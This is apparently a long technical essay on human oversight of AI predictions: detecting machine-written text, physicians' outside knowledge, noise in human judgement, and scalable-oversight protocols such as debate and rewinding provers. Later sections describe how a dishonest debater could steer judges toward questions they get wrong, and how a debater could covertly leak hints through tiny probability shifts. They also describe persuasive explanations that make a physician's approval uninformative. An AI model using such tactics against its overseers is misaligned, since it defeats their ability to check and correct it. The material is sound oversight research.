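People also have misconceptions about randomness. Williams and Griffiths cite research in which people considered sequences most random when they switched between heads and tails 60% or 70% of the time, whereas a fair coin switches half the time. This mistake can help someone distinguish overly alternating sequences from genuine ones. A person who reliably calls the overly alternating sequences random and the genuine ones rigged is wrong every time but has a distinguishing advantage of 1.

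### Recognising machine-written text

When people judge whether a machine wrote a text, their advantage is the absolute difference between the share of machine-written texts and the share of human texts that they call machine-written. Many researchers have concluded that people can't tell the two apart. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments with 4,600 participants in which accuracy was 50–52%, and another in which readers of poetry were right 46.6% of the time. If half of those poems were machine-written, the readers had an advantage of about 0.07, even though they were wrong more often than right.

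Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found a group of people who are much better. They first asked five people to judge 60 short non-fiction articles, half of them by GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. Four of the five rarely or never used such models for writing, and did little better than chance. The fifth edited machine-written text daily and was almost perfect. Russell and colleagues then hired four more people with similar experience, who did about as well without any training or feedback. The table compares these groups with 63 university lecturers from a study that *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, describes as finding accuracy only slightly above chance:

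| Readers | Machine texts called machine-written | Human texts called machine-written | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four people who rarely or never wrote with language models | 56.7% | 52.5% | 0.04 |
| University lecturers | 57% | 36% | 0.21 |
| Five people who often wrote with language models | 92.7% | 3.3% | 0.89 |

Accuracy only slightly above chance can thus be enough to violate a guarantee. A guarantee that no reader would have an advantage above 0.05 would have failed for the lecturers, and by a wide margin for the experienced writers. Over five sets of articles, a majority vote of the experienced writers misclassified only 1 of 300.

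Individual skill was less dependable than the vote. One of the five readers had an advantage of at least 0.80 on each of the first three sets. This reader's advantage dropped to 0.17 on articles from a newer model, o1-pro, and to 0.03 when o1-pro also had instructions to sound human. The reader had taken slang and contractions as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both. Researchers who tested this reader only on o1-pro might have put them in a class of people who can't recognise machine-written text.

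Other evidence on whether experience helps is mixed and mostly indirect. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters looked for machine-written answers in a survey, and the researchers' detection rules also flagged 80% of the respondents the raters suspected. But those rules can be wrong, and the respondents seem to have made little effort to hide what they were doing. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) describes an earlier study in which prior exposure to machine-written text made no significant difference. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) cites research suggesting that seeing more of it online may make it look more human. These findings are compatible with those of Russell and colleagues if writing and editing with a model teaches people things that reading its output doesn't.

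Feedback can also teach people to tell AI text from human text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts, one written by a human and one by GPT-4o. Participants who were told after each pair whether they were right became significantly more accurate. Those who weren't told made the most mistakes when they felt most confident.

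Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) conclude in *Can Humans Tell?* that people cannot tell machine-written text from human text, based on 2,318 judgements by 1,054 people. However, about 98% of the texts were machine-written, which leaves only around 46 judgements of human texts, too few to rule out a moderate advantage. Participants also improved over the first 15 to 20 texts and got worse after about 30.

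An overseer may also use software. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models a text and a simple prompt, without examples or tools. The models' accuracy at judging who wrote the text rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. In a larger test, Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 1 of 9,687 human ones. One of the researchers works for Pangram Labs, which sells a competing detector. A class of tests that described a reader with a chatbot reasonably well in 2024 would therefore be badly wrong by 2026, even if the reader had learned nothing.

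### From a glance to a review

A class's failures under brief viewing are better evidence about deliberate review than its successes. People who can distinguish two textures at a glance can usually still do so with an hour to look, so a class that can't distinguish them fails for review as well. A class that correctly predicts that people can't distinguish two images in 200 milliseconds may still fail for review, because people may be able to tell the images apart once they look around. Julesz also deliberately removed much of what a reviewer relies on. *Bela Julesz in Depth* quotes his aim of restricting images so as to "reduce or eliminate" the influence of memory for meaning and symbolic reasoning.

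Results from colour matching apply to only a small part of deliberate review. If two colours on a medical scan produce the same responses in a physician's cones, the physician can't tell them apart by looking, however long the review lasts. Written files don't lose information in this way, because anyone who can read the print can distinguish any two files that differ by a single letter. Readers are limited by which differences they notice and understand, and this can change with practice, feedback and fatigue. It can also change if they revise their criteria while grading or know something the file omits.

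The experienced writers' 0.89 on machine-written text does not estimate how well a physician could detect errors in a medical program's predictions. A reader has hundreds of words in which to find signs of a machine, whereas the outcome on a patient's file is a single bit. If a program predicts a 50% chance of survival for patients whose true chance is 60%, nobody who sees one file and its outcome can have an advantage above 0.1 on those patients. The 0.89 is more relevant when the overseer reads long reports by an AI system, but readers in the experiments had to judge who wrote a text, and someone who can always do that may still overlook a mistake in it.

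## Knowledge that the predictor does not have

A physician may remember that a patient looked frail or admitted to skipping their tablets. No circuit that reads only the file can reproduce what the physician does with that memory. The memory is *outside knowledge*, meaning information z about a case that the predictor's record x leaves out. If z adds useful information about the outcome to what x contains, no class of functions of x covers the physician, even if the class contains every such function.

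### Splitting the advantage

The physician's answer now depends on z as well, so the test's f(x), the effect of the outcome on the chance of a yes, becomes f(x, z). Because the physician knows the same z about a patient whether the outcome is real or simulated, the earlier calculation gives

advantage = | E[f(x, z)(y − p(x))] |

Now take all the patients who share a file x. Let q(x) be the share of them whose outcome is 1, and let f̄(x) be the average of f(x, z) among them. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, so f·y averages f̄(x)q(x) + Cov(f, y | x). The prediction p(x) is the same for all these patients. Averaging over files gives

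advantage = | E[f̄(x)(q(x) − p(x))] + E[Cov(f(x, z), y | x)] |

An ordinary test of x would detect the part containing q(x) − p(x), and a better predictor can remove it. The covariance does not involve p, so no predictor based on x can change it. If z is unrelated to the outcome once x is known, the covariance is zero and z acts like random noise in the physician's answers. In that case, a class that contains f̄ still covers the physician.

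Suppose that, given x, the outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the predictor correctly outputs 1/2. The physician has a cue z that is 1 for half of the patients and matches the outcome 80% of the time.

| Cue | Outcome | Share of real files | Share of simulated files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The test "cue and outcome are both 1" has an advantage of 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15, which equals the covariance. Every test whose only inputs are x and the outcome has an advantage of zero, including the lookup table with 10³⁰¹ gates.

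A biased prediction can keep a single test from detecting the covariance. If the predictor outputs 0.8 for every file, the cue and the outcome are both 1 on 40% of simulated files, the same as on real files, so the test "cue and outcome are both 1" no longer has an advantage. But the test "cue and outcome are both 0" returns yes on 40% of real files and 10% of simulated ones. The test "the cue matches the outcome" has an advantage of 0.30 whatever constant the predictor outputs, because a simulated outcome matches the cue half the time.

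Outside knowledge gives the physician the largest advantage when they already know the outcome. Against a correct predictor, that advantage can reach 2q(1 − q) on files where outcome 1 has probability q. This is 0.5 when the odds of survival are even, but only 0.095 when 95% of patients survive. On a board that reviews historical files with even odds of survival, a member who remembers what happened to only 2% of the patients still has an advantage of 0.01.

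### Testing for outside knowledge in hospital records

Nobody records z, but one can look for its effects. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) test the hypothesis that an expert's prediction is independent of the outcome once x is known. They pair cases with the same or nearly the same x, and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the expert's two predictions. If the expert knows only x, the swaps should make no systematic difference to accuracy. If the real predictions are more accurate than almost all of the swapped sets, the hypothesis is probably false.

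They applied the test to 3,617 patients with gastrointestinal bleeding who arrived at the emergency departments of three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. Here x consists of the nine inputs to a standard risk score, such as pulse and blood pressure. They treated the physician's decision to hospitalise a patient as a prediction of an adverse outcome, meaning urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of being sent home.

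The physicians were less accurate than a simple rule, but their decisions appear to have drawn on information beyond the nine inputs. They hospitalised 86% of the patients and were right 55% of the time. Hospitalising everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the adverse outcomes, compared with the physicians' 99%. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the physicians' decisions would have made them less accurate in 42 pairs and more accurate in only 2. If the physicians had known only the nine inputs, the two kinds of pair would have been equally likely, and the chance of a result this lopsided would have been less than one in ten billion.

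These counts also give a rough estimate of the covariance. For two patients with the same x, the difference in decisions multiplied by the difference in outcomes averages twice the covariance. That average is (42 − 2)/1,000 = 0.04, so the covariance is about 0.02. The test "the physician's decision agrees with the outcome" would have an advantage of about 0.04 against a predictor that made perfect use of the nine inputs. A guarantee with ε = 0.01 would not cover these physicians. The estimate applies only to patients who had an exact match, who tend to have common combinations of symptoms.

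The decision might also have affected the outcome. A patient in a hospital bed may be more likely to get an urgent procedure than an identical patient at home, which would link decisions to outcomes even if the physician knew nothing beyond x. Alur and colleagues argue that this problem is limited here because a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually chose the treatment, and because readmissions counted as adverse outcomes. But they acknowledge that their method does not account for such effects in general.

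The problem is worse for people whose job is to change outcomes. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the test on the records of five advisers at Georgia State University. Of 20 kinds of advice, five were related to students' grades or continued enrolment in ways that x did not explain. These five made up 67% of all advice given, and three of them were associated with worse outcomes. The advisers may have spotted students in trouble, or the advice may have done harm. The paper proves that data on x, actions and outcomes alone cannot show whether an action was expertly targeted.

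The advisers' notes make it plausible that they had information the predictor did not have. One student had a medical condition that prevented long walks, and the adviser arranged a timetable with classrooms close together. However, the predictor's input, x, covered little more than what the university knew when students enrolled. Some of what the advisers appeared to know, such as the previous term's grades, was in the university's later records.

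### Cases that a class of models cannot separate

Exact pairs are rare when records are detailed. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore replace them with larger groups of cases that a stated class of models cannot separate. A set S of cases is *α-indistinguishable* if, for every model g in the class,

| Cov(g(x), y | x in S) | ≤ α

In other words, every model's output is at most weakly related to the outcome within S. The method divides the population into such sets and uses the expert's prediction to adjust the probabilities within each one. If c is the covariance of the expert's prediction with the outcome in a set, the adjusted probabilities have an average squared error there at least 4c² − 2α lower than that of any model in the class. In the coin example c is 0.15, so using the cue lowers the error by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16.

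In their main experiment, eight algorithms from a public competition and three radiologists examined 500 chest X-rays for a collapsed lung. The radiologists were no better overall than the algorithms. But all eight algorithms gave the same positive answer on 148 of the X-rays (29.6%), and the radiologists could partly distinguish which of these patients had the condition. The reported rates imply that 106 of the 148 had it and 42 did not. One radiologist correctly classified 89 of the 106 and 18 of the 42.

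That is a smaller improvement than "nearly 30% of patients" suggests. This radiologist was right about 107 of the 148 X-rays, while the algorithms were right about 106 by answering yes every time. Another radiologist was right about only 97. The radiologists' answers are useful mainly for adjusting probabilities. By the formula, the first radiologist's answers would lower the squared error in this group by at least 0.012, from about 0.203. Results were similar for two other conditions and inconclusive for two more. The algorithms date from 2021 or earlier, so the share of X-rays in this group may be quite different for current algorithms.

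A clinical follow-up, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), returned to the patients with bleeding. The 2,893 patients used to build the model had 669 different combinations of the nine inputs, and most combinations occurred only a handful of times, so the researchers formed seven groups that no decision tree with at most three successive questions could usefully divide further. Within these groups, the physicians' decisions still carried information about the outcome. But on the other 724 patients, using those decisions lowered the squared error only from 0.1442 to 0.1362, and the difference was not significant.

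This does not contradict the earlier test, because the guaranteed reduction in error depends on the square of the covariance. A covariance of 0.02 guarantees a reduction of only 0.0016, so outside knowledge can violate a strict guarantee while barely improving the predictions.

The follow-up also found that relying on physicians selectively might be more useful than relying on them everywhere. One policy used their decisions in only one of the seven groups and automated 86% of decisions. It hospitalised 53.6% of the patients who turned out not to need hospital care, while the physicians hospitalised 77.0%. But it caught only 97.4% of adverse outcomes, below the 99% minimum in clinical guidelines.

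### Adding the missing information to the record

Adding z to the predictor's input is often the right solution. If x includes the cue, a correct predictor outputs 0.8 or 0.2 instead of 1/2, and the physician's advantage disappears. For example, the risk score for bleeding does not account for whether a patient takes blood thinners, and a hospital could add a field for that.

Supplying the missing knowledge is harder when nobody knows in advance what to record. A university probably had no field for how far each student could walk, and thousands of such facts may matter, each for a few people. Adding a field also does not guarantee that anyone will fill it in. For example, the record of a patient who has rarely seen a doctor may not mention that they take blood thinners.

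Different overseers also know different things. Suppose a second physician has a separate cue that is also right 80% of the time, and the two physicians' errors are independent. After the developer adds the first physician's cue to the predictor, the second physician can still test whether their own cue matches the outcome, with an advantage of 0.19, down from 0.30 before the addition. If the developer adds both cues, a third physician with a similar independent cue has an advantage of 0.14. Each added cue reduces the next physician's advantage, but a guarantee that covers the physicians consulted so far does not necessarily cover the next one.

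*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studies information specific to both a person and an item. The film site MovieLens asked its members how they expected to rate films they had not seen. In 551 cases, the member rated the film at least a day later. The expectations correlated at 0.69 with these ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and at most 0.59 for recommenders the researchers trained. Adding the expectation to all the other data reduced the squared error by 26%.

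A member's earlier expectations about other films could not replace a new expectation, so the site would have to keep asking, and members ignored 98.8% of its requests. This case favours outside knowledge, because the members themselves produced the outcomes being predicted. But on old films with many ratings, the recommenders did as well as the members' expectations or better, which suggests that asking can be unnecessary when there is plenty of data.

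When z is unknown, one can add the person's own decision to the input instead. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses decisions this way, as an approximate summary of private information. In the coin example, the physician's best guess is the cue itself, so no information is lost. A real decision usually leaves out some of what the person knows. Physicians who hospitalise 86% of patients may have different worries about two patients they admit, and could use those worries when they later review the predictions.

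Some of z may already be in x, because physicians leave traces when they act on what they know. A physician who suspects sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, orders tests, and the orders appear in the record. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, cite an evaluation of an early program for predicting sepsis. The program scored 0.62, where guessing scores 0.5, on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the evaluation left out predictions made after the first sign that physicians were planning treatment, the score fell to 0.47. A newer version lost much less in a similar comparison. Yang and colleagues caution that such a drop does not directly measure what the physicians contributed, since leaving out predictions also changes the mix of patients. But a program that depends on these traces can use the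 physician's knowledge only after the physician has acted on it, and may do worse in a hospital where physicians order tests differently.

### Information or computing power

An overseer who knows nothing beyond x can also beat a class of tests by computing something from x that no test in the class computes, as the person who read the last bit of a string did. A developer can, at least in principle, deal with this extra computing power by enlarging the class, but no enlargement can make up for outside knowledge. A physician's general training counts as computing power here, because it helps the physician interpret x but does not distinguish two patients with the same x.

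The experiment on X-rays is about computing power in this sense, because the radiologists saw only the X-ray and could not have used anything else they knew about the patient. However, the answer counted as correct was the majority vote of five other radiologists, so the three may have done well partly because they shared their colleagues' habits. In another experiment by Alur and colleagues, people looked at photographs of groups and guessed whether each group had solved a puzzle. The models received only 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people. People's guesses added information even to those of a more accurate model, but they may have seen something that the features left out.

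Alur and colleagues say that their method does not determine which explanation is right. They suggest that if the class contained everything a person could compute, such as all circuits of limited size, anyone who beat it would need outside knowledge. That is correct but impractical. Circuits of the size estimated earlier for a physician can memorise any real sample, so no data could show that all of them had failed.

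Cases with identical x are better evidence, because no computation on x can separate them. The 1,000 exact pairs in the emergency data therefore point to outside knowledge, or to an effect of the decision on the outcome, rather than to a complicated use of the nine inputs. When the researchers used all 1,808 possible pairs, 265 were not exact, and a physician could have separated those by computing something from the small differences. To justify using near matches, Alur and colleagues assume that an expert is almost equally likely to make a given decision in two similar cases. This assumption excludes an expert who applies a complicated rule to x, so a test that relies on it cannot show that no such rule exists.

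When records are long, even near matches are scarce. If every file in a sample is different, some function of x reproduces all of the physician's decisions and another reproduces all of the outcomes. The sample is then compatible with a physician who knows only x and computes extremely well. Distinguishing this physician from one who knows something beyond x requires either an assumption about how complicated the physician's rule can be or an experiment that controls what the physician sees.

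A hospital could run such an experiment by randomly choosing which patients a physician meets and which the physician judges from the file alone. Any advantage over the predictor on the patients the physician did not meet would have to come from the file, and a larger class of tests might account for it. If meeting patients increased the advantage, the increase would be evidence that the physician had learned something not in the file, and the hospital would have to record more or keep asking the physician.

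## Inconsistent and systematically mistaken judgements

An overseer who has all the relevant information can still judge it wrongly. *Noise* is the part of a person's error that varies when the same question is asked again, and *systematic error* is the part that stays the same. A person who makes either kind of error can still fit a test class. If a physician ignores the file and tosses a coin in one review out of five, f(x) and the physician's advantage both shrink by a fifth. As noted earlier, being wrong every time doesn't reduce the advantage. Errors matter once we treat a person's answers as verdicts, as in a debate, where the judge decides who wins.

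### Measuring noise and systematic error

One can measure noise by asking the same question twice. In 2021 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS gave about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, who ran the experiment, reported that the committees reached different decisions on 23% of these papers, and estimated that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference repeated the process. These figures imply that each committee accepted about 23% of the papers. Two committees that accepted 23% at random would have disagreed on 35%, so the reviewers did only a little better than chance.

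Some of this disagreement may come from stable differences between reviewers. Two committees with different tastes would disagree even if no reviewer ever changed their mind. A reviewer's fixed preference is a systematic error if the same reviewer always decides, but it acts like noise if each paper goes to a randomly chosen reviewer.

The experiment can't show how often the committees were wrong, because nobody knows which papers deserved to be accepted. If a judge answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability h, two independent answers differ with probability 2h(1 − h), which is 0.18 whether h is 0.9 or 0.1.

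Measuring systematic error requires questions with known answers. The psychologist Shane Frederick asked students how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer is 5 cents, but 10 cents comes to mind first. Daniel Kahneman reported in his Nobel lecture that 164 of 293 students at the University of Michigan (56%) got it wrong.

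The table shows how often a majority vote is right if every voter has the same chance of being right and the votes are independent:

| Chance that one answer is right | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.98 | over 0.9999 |
| 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 0.44 (the bat and the ball) | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.02 | under 0.0001 |

As a panel of overseers grows, its majority verdict settles on whichever answer is more common among them. Voting therefore removes inconsistency, but if the more common answer is wrong, it also removes the occasional right one. Voting also helps less when the members' errors are not independent. If a misleading summary fools every member on a fifth of the questions, the panel can be right on at most 80% of them.

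*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error in human supervision. It asks whether pooling several people's judgements, weighted by their confidence, would help. That depends on whether confident people are right more often. In the experiment with Czech texts described earlier, participants without feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most confident, so weighting by confidence would have favoured their worst judgements. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that judges' biases can lead to systematic errors in debate too.

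### The human oracle

Theorists often model a person in a computation as a *human oracle*, which lets them avoid describing how the person thinks. The oracle is a black box H that maps each question x to a probability distribution over answers. Asking the person a question means drawing one answer from H(x). A computation M that can consult the person is written M(H). It might divide a long report into claims, ask the person about each one and combine the answers.

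Modelling the overseer as an oracle H avoids having to choose a circuit class. If a theorem holds for every oracle, nobody has to estimate how large a circuit would be needed to match a physician's judgement. The model also allows for outside knowledge, because a physician's memory of a patient is part of what determines H(x).

A result *relativises* if it holds for every oracle. Many famous results do not, including a classical method by which one powerful but untrusted *prover* can convince a weak checker of the result of a long computation. The method turns the computation into polynomials and evaluates them at numbers other than 0 and 1. This fails when the computation includes a person, such as a physician asked whether a scan shows a tumour, because setting one bit of that question to 7 does not produce another question.

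The model also assumes that a person's answer depends only on the question, not on what they have already seen or said, and that the answers either define the truth or track it. If they define it, M(H) is correct by definition, and a theorem can show at most that an AI system has reported what the person would have concluded. If they don't, as when the question is whether a patient has a tumour, the model needs a further assumption about how often the person is right.

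### Rare errors in unknown places

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes such an assumption. Ideally, M(H) would be safe whatever mistakes the person makes. M would then have to ask enough questions to see through the noise, and find other questions to ask wherever the person is systematically wrong. Irving considers this a lot to demand, so he assumes instead that the person is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, without assuming that anyone knows which ones:

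Pr[H(x) is wrong] ≤ ε, for x drawn from a distribution μ

He then changes the rules of debate to allow for these errors. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice's statement, may pick a set of questions with total probability at most ε under μ. During the debate, Bob can replace the person's answer to any of these questions with anything he likes.

The person's actual mistakes form one of the sets that Bob could have picked, so if Alice's argument survives every choice he could make, it also survives those mistakes. Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her statement is robust to a fraction ε of errors. If their computing power is limited, he expects the result to cover only sets of errors that a debater can describe efficiently.

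Bob's set can be far too large to write down, because it may contain any question that anyone could ask. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking Cliff whether he rejects a given question. The judge restores Cliff to the same saved state each time, so his answers can't depend on one another. The judge also tests Cliff on random questions from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many. Irving notes that Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and that this could be very hard.

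### Which questions count

The error rate ε means little without the question distribution μ. Suppose 10,000 questions come up equally often in ordinary life and a person answers 100 of them wrongly, an error rate of 1%. If debaters draw half their questions from those 100, the person's error rate rises to 50%, even though they still answer each question the same way.

If a judge initially errs on a fraction ε of questions, and no question becomes more than R times as common, the error rate is at most Rε. When ε is 1%, keeping this bound to at most 5% requires R to be no more than 5. A dishonest debater has an incentive to exceed that limit, because it can win by steering the argument towards a question the judge gets wrong.

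Selection can have this effect even if nobody intends it. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 attempts at a hard problem and only one succeeds. A reviewer who approves the one success and 1% of the failures judges about 99% of the attempts correctly, but about 100 of the 101 attempts they approve are failures. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns of a related problem in safety research done by AI systems, in which optimisation concentrates mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

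Irving distinguishes the natural distribution of questions that people normally receive from the distribution that trained debaters produce. Watching the debaters will always reveal the second distribution, but not how often people answer its questions correctly. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, therefore state their assumption about human reliability for the questions that people actually judge. They sketch how a developer might argue that an AI research system trained by debate will not sabotage its work. They exclude value judgements and limit the system to conceptual and empirical questions, partly because they expect people to have less systematic bias on such questions. This limit makes the assumption more plausible, but they do not measure the bias that remains.

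### Wei Dai's objections

Commenting on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε by experiment, since we don't know the true answers to many of the questions we would want to ask people. Irving replied that using more resources, such as teams of experts with more time, will sometimes produce more accurate answers, which provides some evidence about ε if μ is known. For example, if a team checked a person's answers to 299 random questions from μ and found no mistakes, we could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%. However, the team would miss any mistakes it shared with the person, just as a panel of Michigan students would have wrongly confirmed that the ball costs 10 cents.

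Irving also suggested increasing ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then reducing it slightly. He admitted that this "isn't amazing". This method would show how much error the work can tolerate, which may be more or less than the error people make.

Wei Dai also questioned whether Alice could win many debates under these rules. He imagined replacing the person with a device that correctly determines whether any computer program will eventually stop. Alice and Bob debate whether one particular program stops, and μ makes all programs equally likely. Only a tiny fraction of programs are relevant to this one, so Bob can overwrite the answers for all of them. If he can overwrite 1% of the answers for programs 1,000 bits long, he can change about 10²⁹⁹ answers. The objection depends on Bob choosing which answers to overwrite after he learns the question, and he does so in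 Irving's protocol because the judge poses the question before saving the copy of Bob.

Counting only the questions that debates ask limits Bob more, but not enough. In 1,000 debates of 100 questions each, a 1% limit lets Bob overwrite 1,000 answers, which could be every answer in ten debates. To prevent this, the limit has to apply within each debate. That helps Alice, but it requires a stronger assumption about people, that their errors are spread thinly over every argument they judge.

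### Computations that survive wrong answers

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) calls a computation *ε-robust* if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers in that computation change. If a changed answer alters later questions, the later answers count as changed only if they are wrong for the new questions. When the oracle is a person, a robust computation gives the right result even if the person is wrong on up to a fraction ε of the questions it asks.

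If 66 of the 99 papers in the earlier example really support the claim, changing 16 answers still leaves 50 in support, which is a majority, so the computation is robust for ε up to 16/99, or about 0.16. If a schedule must meet all 50 of its requirements, a single changed answer reverses the result.

Robustness also makes it possible to check an AI system's work without a second system to argue against it. A single prover carries out the computation, fixes a list of all the questions and answers, and proves that the claimed result follows from the list. If the result is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong. The verifier asks the person about t random entries, and misses every wrong answer with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. Catching a false result 95% of the time takes 29 questions if ε = 0.1 and 299 if ε = 0.01. The earlier spot checks had to find a single fault, but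 here a false result requires many wrong answers, so the number of questions is of order 1/ε however many times the computation consulted the person.

The restriction to robust computations matters. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method works for every computation with an oracle. For example, if the result is whether a person answers yes to an odd number of 1,000 questions, one false answer reverses the result, and a verifier who checks 100 answers has only a 10% chance of finding the false one.

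Chen and colleagues suggest using redundancy to make computations robust, such as rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This doesn't work well for one of their examples, a legal contract in which every passage must be correct. Suppose a contract has 1,000 passages, all correct, and r people judge each one. Changing just over half the votes on one passage reverses the result. That is about r/2 of the 1,000r answers, or 1 in 2,000, and the fraction barely depends on r. A 95% chance of catching a false result would therefore take about 6,000 questions, six times as many as asking one person about every passage.

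Robustness doesn't prevent errors from becoming concentrated either. If the computation is fixed, the AI system can't choose the questions freely, but it may have written the contract they are about. If it learned to write contracts by seeking people's approval, those people may misjudge far more than 1% of the passages it writes, even if they misjudge only 1% in ordinary contracts.

### Rewinding the prover

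The verifier must be sure that the prover fixed its list before learning which entries the verifier would check. In the most efficient of their protocols for robust computations, Chen and colleagues ensure this with cryptography, so that protocol is secure only against provers with realistic computing power. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) instead rely on the verifier's control of the machine that runs the prover. The verifier saves the prover's state once the list is fixed, asks for one entry, restores the saved state and asks for another. The prover can't adapt its answers to the other questions, because it doesn't remember them. Irving keeps Cliff's answers independent in the same way.

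This method is secure even against a prover with unlimited computing power, as long as the verifier restores every place where the prover can store notes. The prover encodes its list so that the verifier can check whether the result follows from the list by reading only a few places in the encoding. The number of oracle questions is again of order 1/ε.

Guan and colleagues tested the method with an image classifier as the oracle instead of a person. The classifier guesses a handwritten digit from six visible pixels and was right for 59.4% of random pixel selections. Each computation ran it on many such selections from one image and took a majority vote on whether the image showed a given digit. As the number of selections rose from 256 to about 67 million, the median number of queries the verifier made stayed between 74 and 80, usually about 76, because ε stayed at about 0.31. The verifier's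 chance of accepting a false result was at most about one in a trillion, and nine queries would have been enough to keep it below 5%.

The experiment shows that the method takes little work for the verifier, but not that this task needs it. Guan and colleagues point out that the verifier could have estimated the majority from about as many random selections without a prover. They also chose 50 images whose smallest computations were fairly robust, so the results don't show how common robustness is.

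The theorem assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, which a person may not do. Suppose a person gives their usual answer 95% of the time and the prover has listed all their usual answers correctly. The chance that all 76 checks match is 0.95⁷⁶, or about 2%. If seven people with the same usual answers voted on each question, and their lapses were independent, the chance would rise to about 98.5%, but this would require 532 answers. Voting would make the oracle more consistent, but where the usual answer is wrong, the verifier would still be checking the prover's work against a wrong answer.

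### What a correct verdict leaves open

Other protocols allow for noise by treating the oracle as random. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras in which each of the oracle's answers is an independent random draw, even when a question is repeated. At each step of a computation, Alice reports the probability that the next bit is 1, and the debaters draw the bit accordingly. Bob can stop the debate and challenge her number, and the verifier then estimates the probability by asking the oracle repeatedly.

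Here the oracle's probabilities define the truth, so systematic error can't arise. Removing the noise still takes many answers. The protocol's parameter d is 150 when a small change in the oracle's probabilities changes the final probability by no more than the same amount. The verifier then has to detect errors of 1/600, for which the protocol prescribes at least 20 million answers per challenge. The standard bound used earlier gives about 660,000 for 95% confidence. No person could answer the same question that many times or forget their previous answer each time.

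Holland and colleagues ask whether Alice can reveal something the debate isn't about without losing. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and she wants to hint at whether neglected maintenance was the cause. She can raise all her reported probabilities by a small amount Δ if it was, and lower them by Δ if it wasn't. Holland and colleagues prove that if Δ is below 1/(16d), or 1/2,400 in this example, her chance of winning against an honest Bob stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation answers yes.

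The hints add up over a long debate. By their theorem, the information revealed over T steps grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until little is left to reveal. (Their discussion gives ΔT instead, but Δ²T is consistent with needing about 1/Δ² tosses to detect a coin's bias of Δ.) With a shift of 1/2,400, the hints become substantial after roughly 6 million steps. The result assumes that every step is appreciably random, because Alice has little room to shift a probability close to 0 or 1. It covers only how much information the transcript contains, so it doesn't show that a person would notice that information or change their mind.

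Holland and colleagues partly address this by letting Bob challenge Alice's average error over the last W steps, which catches a steady shift of 1/(d√W) or more. Alice wins with probability at most 1/150 if she uses such a shift, but still wins with probability at least 3/5 if she is honest and her claim is true. Catching a shift of 1/2,400 when d is 150 requires a W of 256, so the verifier has to estimate the oracle's probabilities for 256 steps instead of one.

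## Judges whose standards change over time and with what they see

Unlike a human oracle, real overseers change their standards as they work. A physician who has read 500 of a program's predictions may judge the next one differently than they would have on the first day, because they have learned something, grown used to the program, or found its explanations persuasive.

### Adding the date and the history to the test

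To describe such a person, let t be the date and h everything they have seen so far, including the program's outputs. The function that determines their advantage now depends on both:

f(x; t, h) = Pr[A(x, 1; t, h) = yes] − Pr[A(x, 0; t, h) = yes]

Suppose the class contains the person's test for every date t and every history h they might have. Once t and h are fixed, the person's test is a member of the class, so their advantage on a new case from the same population is at most ε. This bound holds whatever caused their test to change, even if it was the program itself, as long as the history contains no outside knowledge about the new case. An auditor who adapts questions within one analysis is a special case.

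Influence alone therefore doesn't break a guarantee, but it can make the person's approval uninformative. Suppose a program overstates survival, and a physician would have an advantage of 0.10 against it. If its explanations persuade the physician to approve every file, f is zero and so is the advantage. If the physician instead stops checking a random 60% of files, the advantage falls to 0.04. The physician then needs about six times as many files to notice the fault, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the advantage.

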